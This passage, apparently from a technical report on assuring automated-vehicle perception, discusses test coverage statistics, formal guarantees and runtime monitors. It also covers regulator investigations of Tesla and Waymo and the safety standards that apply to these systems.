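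Whether two scenes count as different depends on how the graph is built. With Mühlenstädt and Bause's default settings, which they intend for city traffic, the graph links an oncoming vehicle directly to the car only if it is within 100 metres. On a country road, two cars approaching each other at 25 metres per second each close that distance in two seconds. If there is no other traffic, an oncoming vehicle farther away appears as an unconnected node, so the links are the same whether it is 120 metres away, which would make overtaking deadly, or a kilometre away. Longer distance limits would help, but they would also produce more distinct graphs, many of which would occur only once.

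A more serious weakness of a graph built by the perception system is that it omits whatever the system misses. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the graph shows an empty road, and the scene is counted as another example of one. The dataset then contains no sign of the situation the detector got wrong. Human labels avoid this problem except where the labellers missed something themselves.

### Hazard checklists

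An alternative is to start from what can go wrong. Chemical engineers have long used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant part by part and applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to each. CV-HAZOP, which Zendel and colleagues published in 2015, does the same for computer vision. "More" applied to a light source, for instance, suggests glare. The resulting checklist has more than 900 hazards. Zendel and colleagues marked where these occurred in two public sets of stereo images, Middlebury and KITTI, and then ran six depth-estimation programs on the images. The programs did markedly worse on image regions with a listed hazard than on average, which is evidence that the list identifies real difficulties.

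The guide words help people think of hazards that never appeared in their data. But an image shows only one moment. Proma and Alexander (2023) note that a related method by the same group deals only with static scenes and with videos in which nothing reacts to the machine. They describe a delivery robot that meets two people with a pane of glass between them. It correctly detects both people but mistakes the glass for a gap and drives into it. Tests designed to exercise every component of the robot may never include this case, because no component was built to deal with it. Proma and Alexander consider coverage of situations more promising, but say it needs more empirical research.

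Measures of activity inside the network have the same limitation, because they show which neurons a test activated but not what was in front of the car. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, earlier studies found that activating more neurons does not always expose more faults. The paper recommends testing close to the limits of the guarantees instead, for example with errors near the largest that a perception contract allows.

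### Two estimates of the unseen

No checklist can count what its writers failed to imagine, but under some assumptions the data themselves contain a clue. Suppose that a fleet has logged 10,000 scenes, sorted into types, and that 120 of the types occur exactly once. Remove one scene at random and ask whether its type appears among the other 9,999. It does not if the scene is one of those 120, so the chance that the removed scene is new to the rest is 120 in 10,000. The next scene on the road is in nearly the same position as the removed one. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is therefore

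$$P(\text{next scene is of a new type})\approx\frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{scenes logged}}=\frac{120}{10{,}000}=1.2\%$$

Engineers can also ask how often the system fails. If the failure rate is $p$ and the $n$ trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

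$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 10,000 scenes, the failure rate is at most about 0.03 per cent. Showing that a car fails less than once in a billion kilometres would take three billion kilometres without a failure. Mühlenstädt and Bause cite earlier work that uses the term "approval trap" for a developer's need for billions of test kilometres before release. If engineers change the software, the count has to start again unless they can argue that the old results still apply.

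The figures of 1.2 and 0.03 per cent are compatible, even though developers fear new situations most. The system handled all 120 scenes that were the only ones of their type without a failure, which gives a bound of $3/120$, or 2.5 per cent, on the failure rate for such scenes. Multiplying 1.2 per cent by 2.5 per cent gives 0.03 per cent again. Engineers can therefore conclude from a clean record that failures are rare overall, but the car could still fail in as many as one in 40 new types of situation.

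Both estimates assume that the scenes are independent and come from the conditions the car will meet. This assumption is slightly stronger than exchangeability. Ten thousand successive frames of one traffic jam are closer to one trial than to ten thousand. The formula $3/n$ also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure, which is doubtful for missed detections if the only record is the detector's own output.

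The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how finely the engineers divide scenes into types. Of the 54 cut-ins in Argoverse 2 with known weather, 34 were in sunshine and 20 under cloud. No kind of weather occurs exactly once, so the estimated chance of new weather is zero, although the sample has no cut-in in rain, snow or haze. If the engineers also distinguished every make of car and every street, nearly every scene would be unique and the estimated chance of a new type would be close to 100 per cent. Both figures follow correctly from the formula, so the engineers have to decide which differences matter to the perception system, and often nobody knows which ones do.

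### The heavy tail

Developers hope to close the gap by driving, recording unexpected situations and changing the system to handle them. In 2018 Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that this may fail if unexpected situations have a heavy tail, meaning that very rare kinds together make up a large share of them. Two hypothetical cases show why. In both, the car encounters an unexpected situation every 10,000 kilometres, and the developers fix every kind they find in two million kilometres of testing.

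| | A few fairly common kinds | Very many rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 20 | 50,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 200,000 km | 500 million km |
| Surprises during the test | about 200 | about 200 |
| Rate before the fixes | one in 10,000 km | one in 10,000 km |
| Expected rate after the fixes | one in 220 million km | one in 10,040 km |

In the left-hand case, the test finds every kind about ten times, and the fixes remove nearly all the risk. In the right-hand case, the developers do the same amount of work, fix about 200 different problems and improve the rate by 0.4 per cent. Real traffic presumably has both common and rare kinds, so early fixes bring large gains that then level off.

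A developer can tell from the test log which case is closer to the truth. Almost no kind of surprise occurs exactly once on the left, while nearly all do on the right, where the Good-Turing estimate correctly makes it almost certain that the next surprise will be new. A developer whose latest 200 problems all have different causes should therefore not expect the next 200 fixes to make much difference. The argument is weaker if one fix covers many kinds of surprise at once, as a detector for obstacles of any class would.

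### Datasets of rare events

Surprises are rare in ordinary driving, so developers also collect them deliberately. WOD-E2E, which Waymo released in 2025, contains 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours, chosen for situations that occur with a frequency below 0.03 per cent. If that is a share of driving time, those 12 hours correspond to at least 40,000 hours on the road. Such collections are useful for finding faults, but neither estimate above applies to them because the scenes are not a random sample. A failure rate of 10 per cent on selected scenes cannot be converted into a rate for ordinary driving without knowing how often each kind of scene occurs.

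Detections of rare events are also harder to use, because even a low error rate can produce more false reports than true ones. In Ramdhan and colleagues' test, the vision-language model recognised the extended stop sign in all seven clips that had one. It also reported an extended stop sign in seven of the 850 drives that had none, an error rate of only 0.8 per cent, so half of its reports were correct. If one drive in 10,000 contained a stopped school bus, the same error rate would produce about 82 false reports for each true one.

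Locating the event was harder than detecting it. When the method also had to track the right bus and cover at least half of the time its sign was out, it found four of the seven events and reported nine that did not match. It detected a school bus without an extended sign in all 54 drives that had one, but tracked it for at least half of its time in view in only 31. Many of the 23 failures happened because something partly hid the bus.

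Engineers can name a school bus in advance, but a detector may mislabel or miss an object whose class is not on its list, such as a mattress on a motorway. Adding sensors has not solved this. *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (Weißenberg, 2026), an article in the German engineering weekly *VDI nachrichten*, reports that neither Tesla's camera-only cars nor the multi-sensor vehicles of Waymo and most other manufacturers reliably recognise unusual situations.

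The same arithmetic applies to a detector of unknown objects as to the stop-sign check. If such objects appear in 0.03 per cent of frames, at least half of the detector's alarms can be genuine only if it wrongly flags no more than about 0.03 per cent of the other frames.

### Can a formal model of the world support a guarantee?

A proof might cover every situation even if data cannot, provided that it rests on a sound model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes the case for this approach for AI systems in general. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the model. Perception contracts and the reachability analyses described earlier are small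 examples of this structure.

Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols. It applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate, and most situations of interest are too complex to model accurately enough. A prediction also requires someone to measure the initial conditions. In a car, the perception system makes that measurement by producing a list of detected objects. If the list omits a pedestrian, even a correct proof about braking does not show that the car will stop for that pedestrian.

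Defenders of formal models can answer that a cautious model does not have to be accurate. A model that allows for everything a pedestrian could do does not have to predict what she will do, and one that treats any solid object as an obstacle does not need a list of classes. *Perception Simplex*'s theorem about lidar takes this cautious approach and was precise enough to yield a speed limit.

However, a cautious model can make the car impractically slow. Suppose the model allows a pedestrian to step out from behind any parked van at 2 metres per second, and the car passes the van with one metre to spare. She can be in the car's path half a second after she becomes visible, so the car must be able to stop within the distance it would cover in half a second. With braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of a tenth of a second, it can do this only at speeds up to 4.8 metres per second (17 km/h). With a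 delay of half a second, no speed is safe. A usable model therefore has to rule out some behaviour that is physically possible, and the guarantee then depends on how often people behave that way. Dickson's objection seems right for city traffic. It is much weaker for a runway or a fenced warehouse, where the operator controls what can enter.

The difficulty lies in the proofs' premises, so better tools for finding proofs would not resolve it. A more promising approach is to have the system check those premises while it operates. An inertial sensor can measure the car's pitch and correct the distance calculation. A program can count missing lidar returns to recognise fog, which would violate one of the constraints behind the lidar theorem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes that a component answer "unknown" when a premise fails, as well as when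 its uncertainty is high. The failure then raises an alarm instead of going unnoticed, and the car can slow down or stop.

Such checks cover only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, and they have assumptions of their own, such as a working inertial sensor. There is also a limit that no amount of care in writing them removes. If two scenes $s_1$ and $s_2$ produce the same sensor data, every monitor $m$ that sees only those data must give the same verdict on both:

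$$h(s_1)=h(s_2)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m(h(s_1))=m(h(s_2))$$

For the delivery robot, the two scenes are an open gap between two people and a gap filled by clean glass. If the robot's sensors record the same thing for both, its monitor must either raise an alarm at every gap or let the robot drive into the glass. An ultrasonic sensor could distinguish the scenes because its pulses bounce off glass, but an engineer would know to add one only after thinking of glass.

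## What do deployed vehicles and regulators rely on?

Companies already run cars on public roads with perception systems that nobody has fully specified or verified. Waymo, Mobileye and Nvidia each add a separate check to their learned software, but they have published much more about how these checks are arranged than about how often they work.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a learned encoder turns the sensor data into objects and embeddings. A vision-language model adds hints about unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on a road where the lanes are physically clear. Another network, the World Decoder, uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car.

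In Waymo's vehicles, a separate program checks every proposed path. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this validation layer a "hard backstop" against paths that break physical limits or traffic laws or risk a collision. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, on the reason for this caution: "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate."

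The layer has the same role as the monitor in a Simplex architecture, but it is not simple enough to verify by hand. Waymo calls it AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is of the learned model. The World Decoder produces both the paths and the "signals for trajectory validation". The learned model also produces the list of objects that Waymo says makes validation possible. If the layer has no other source, a pedestrian the encoder misses would be absent from both the plan and the check. Neither document mentions a separate detector for the layer.

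The published results are for the whole car. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in the same cities, depending on crash severity. This is much stronger evidence than any of the simulations described earlier, but it does not show how much the validation layer contributed. Waymo's two descriptions do not report how many dangerous paths the layer lets through or how many harmless ones it blocks.

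### Mobileye's distance rule

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has published a formal specification for the planner. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced it as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front. It assumes that the front car may brake as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time $\rho$ and then brakes less hard:

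$$d_{min}=v_r\,\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time, $b_r$ is the minimum braking the rear car must achieve, and $b_f$ is the maximum braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. For example, if both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and $a$, $b_r$ and $b_f$ are 2, 6 and 8 m/s², the minimum distance is $10+0.25+36.75-25$, or 22 metres.

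Other rules cover sideways distance, right of way and road users who may be hidden from view. The model's proof shows that if everybody follows the rules, nobody collides. But the formula takes positions and speeds as given. If the required gap is 22 metres, the true gap is 20 and the perception system measures 24, the car calculates that it is safe when it is two metres too close.

Mobileye relies on redundancy to handle perception errors, in a scheme it calls Primary–Guardian–Fallback. A primary subsystem produces an answer, such as the course of the lane. A guardian checks whether that answer is valid, and a fallback supplies another if the guardian rejects it. An ordinary majority vote would not work because two subsystems rarely draw exactly the same lane.

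The final answer can be wrong in three ways:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

Each way requires at least two errors. If each subsystem errs independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the total is

$$\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)=3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3$$

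For $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is about three errors in a million. If each subsystem instead fails only in a tenth of the hardest 1 per cent of situations, like the two detectors in the earlier example, the total is about 280 errors in a million. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth without data on how often the subsystems fail together.

### Nvidia's two driving programs

Nvidia's design runs two complete driving programs side by side. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the design at the CES trade fair in January 2026, using a Mercedes-Benz CLA as the example. One program is a learned model from the Alpamayo family that turns sensor data into a planned path. The other is conventional, built from separate modules whose decisions engineers can trace. A "policy and safety evaluator" lets the learned program drive when it classifies the situation as one that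 program can handle, and otherwise switches to the conventional program.

The evaluator has the hardest task in this design because it must recognise a difficult scene before the learned program makes a mistake in it. Huang gave no figures for how often it fails. The conventional program also relies on learned perception, since such programs normally use neural networks to detect objects. Its advantage is that engineers can inspect the list of objects passed from detection to planning.

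### Tesla's check on its own cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes the car while a human driver supervises. It uses only cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust is impairing the cameras and warn the driver. This degradation detection system is a runtime monitor in this report's terms.

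The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has been investigating the monitor since October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) and expanded it from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million. The document that opened the analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

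In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The document does not give the number of crashes for each failure. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. On this evidence, both perception and the check on perception failed. Glare is a plausible common cause, since it can hide a car from the detector and also mislead a monitor that uses the same cameras. Detecting glare in an image should still be easier than finding a car hidden by it.

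Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA closed the first stage of the case, it did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars. The agency is concerned about the monitor both with and without the update. It also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling led the company to report too few crashes.

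In July, NHTSA still needed information from the company about two versions of the check, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked for the size of their training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the alarm thresholds, and the counts of correct and incorrect classifications. These questions imply that the check is itself a learned classifier. The agency also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, its detection, the alert and the system switching off.

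A correct alarm helps only if the driver notices it. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks in its letter what studies supported the decision. It also quotes public statements that may have shaped drivers' expectations. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a user who had written that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions." Taken literally, his reply would put dense fog inside FSD's operational design domain.

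NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the detection of real problems. On the day of the letter, the agency closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

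Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. An engineering analysis is a stage of an investigation, not a finding that the cars are defective.

### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The bus had its lights flashing and its stop sign out, but Waymo said the car could not see either, according to the TechCrunch article *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*.

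Waymo's recall of 3,067 vehicles had a different cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while its signals were still active. The cars had a rule against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to make room.

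These cars had responded to the bus correctly at first. The error arose in prediction, which wrongly found that the car was an obstruction, and in planning, which ranked the rule about obstruction above the duty to wait. Each rule is reasonable alone. A monitor could have caught the conflict with a short formula:

$$\Box\big(\text{waiting for bus}\wedge\text{signals active}\Rightarrow\bigcirc\,\text{stationary}\big)$$

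Waymo describes its validation layer as a check against traffic laws, so one might expect it to block these paths, but the recall report does not mention the layer. The recalled software may have lacked a rule against these paths, applied the same wrong ranking, or received a false value for "signals active". According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company assesses major changes against twelve acceptance criteria before release, but cars with this fault still reached the road.

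Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The two counts may not cover the same events, but some of the violations could have had causes other than the fault.

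Violations continued after the correction. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of them, on 12 January.

On a clear morning, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered no, although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then passed the bus, as did five human drivers, and nobody crashed.

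This time the immediate fault was in the human check, because the person consulted about a predicate gave the wrong value. The report does not explain why, or how the car's own software had classified the signals. A more cautious rule would keep the car stationary until its sensors also detected that the stop arms were folded, but the car would then wait longer whenever the sensors were wrong.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the correction. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The causes of those incidents as a group are therefore unknown. The Independent reported that Waymo had met the Austin district to collect data on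 the buses' light patterns, which suggests that recognising the signals was one concern.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is confidential in the agency's document. To calculate a failure rate, outsiders would also need to know how many stopped buses the cars had encountered.

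For two other faults, Waymo responded first by narrowing the operational design domain. Some of its cars could slow down but still drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. NHTSA listed tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim remedy. According to another NHTSA recall notice, other cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, so Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. Such limits protect the car even if its perception system cannot recognise a flood or a closed lane, but they also keep it off roads where it would have driven safely.

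### When the car stops in a live lane

Many of the designs described earlier treat braking as the safe response to uncertainty. Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show that a stationary car on a fast road is dangerous. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes how the news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with the US regulator.

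In Florida, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a motorway at about 9.25 pm. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, and the Tesla's driver died. In Arizona, another Model 3 stopped on a motorway just after 3 am, and a pickup truck hit it from behind, again killing the driver. The filing for each crash records a speed of zero and a driver assistance system verified as engaged.

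Tesla withheld the description of each crash, the software version and the entry about the operating area as confidential business information. Nobody outside the company and the agency can tell from the filings whether the cars stopped because of a ghost object, an automatic response to an inattentive driver, a hardware fault or something else, so these crashes can't be counted as proven false alarms by a perception monitor. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that redactions also limit what the public can learn from three further cases.

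Stopping is dangerous in this setting because the drivers behind must then avoid a collision. A lorry travelling at 25 m/s needs 100 metres to stop if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s². At night, the driver may not realise that the car ahead is stationary until the lorry is closer than that. A fallback for motorways therefore has to keep the car moving to an exit or the hard shoulder where possible, which requires some working perception.

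### What the standards require

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. Developers also follow voluntary standards. Europe and many countries elsewhere require approval before sale under UN regulations. None of the main standards or regulations requires a formal specification of what a perception network should detect.

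| Document | Status | Can a monitor replace verification of the network? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, hazards without a malfunction | published in 2022 | no; it is one possible safety measure |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | published in 2024 | no; it can support the safety argument |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | third edition, 2023 | only if the developer can justify it |
| ASTM F3269, complex functions in aircraft | revised in 2021 | largely, if the monitor and backup are verified |
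| European aviation agency's AI rules | proposed in November 2025 | no; it can reduce the remaining risk |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | in force since 2021 | not addressed; approval rests on tests and audits |

The older standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 adds hazards that occur without one. For example, a network can miss a pedestrian in glare even though its hardware and code work as built. Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions such as glare and sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They test the known hazardous scenarios and gather evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The standard sets no universal limit for that risk, so developers have to justify their own.

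ISO/PAS 8800 applies this approach to AI components and adds requirements for their data. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the component, show that the datasets suit those requirements, and keep monitoring the component after release. Proofs of local robustness can be part of the evidence but are not required.

The central requirement of UL 4600 is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. Koopman, whose heavy-tail argument appeared earlier, led work on the original draft. The standard lists many points that the argument must address, including perception and machine learning, but prescribes no particular technology. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show during operation whether the argument's assumptions still hold. For Tesla's monitor, a suitable indicator might be the number of times the cameras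 lost sight of the road without an alert.

ASTM F3269 comes closest to allowing a monitor in place of a verified network. It describes a version of the Simplex architecture for aircraft, so developers can concentrate the strictest verification on the monitor, the switch and the backup. The monitor's inputs must also be trustworthy. An altimeter can be trustworthy enough for a rule about minimum height, but a rule about obstacles needs an obstacle detector, and if that detector is a learned network, it still needs assurance. Developers who follow the practice also need the aviation authority to accept the design before the aircraft can be certified.

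The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and opened them to consultation. They build on guidance under which developers define the operational design domain, show that the data represent it, and provide evidence that the network performs as well on new data. EASA accepts formal methods as one source of evidence. It also recognises that a network may not be fully explainable, so the guidance supplements assurance of the learning process with monitoring and other safeguards to limit the remaining risk.

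UN Regulation 157 does contain a requirement that a machine could check, although it applies to the vehicle and not to the network. If another vehicle cuts in at a speed $v$ metres per second slower than the car, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

$$\frac{v}{2\times 6}+0.35\ \text{seconds}$$

The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for delay. With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The regulation also requires the other vehicle's sideways movement to have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. On a test track, examiners can measure all these quantities independently of the car's perception system, which a monitor on the road cannot do.

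The same regulation covers automatic stops when a driver does not take over. The car must brake gently and switch on its hazard lights, which warns the traffic behind, but it may still stop in a lane with moving traffic.

A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving in general and require a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reports from operation. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and forwarded it for a vote planned for June.

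Driver assistance falls under UN Regulation 171, which leaves the human driver responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's supervised FSD under this regulation in April 2026, according to Popa, and an EU-wide vote was expected in October. At Tesla's request, the authority kept its safety review secret, so outsiders cannot check what evidence it accepted about the cameras or the software that monitors them.
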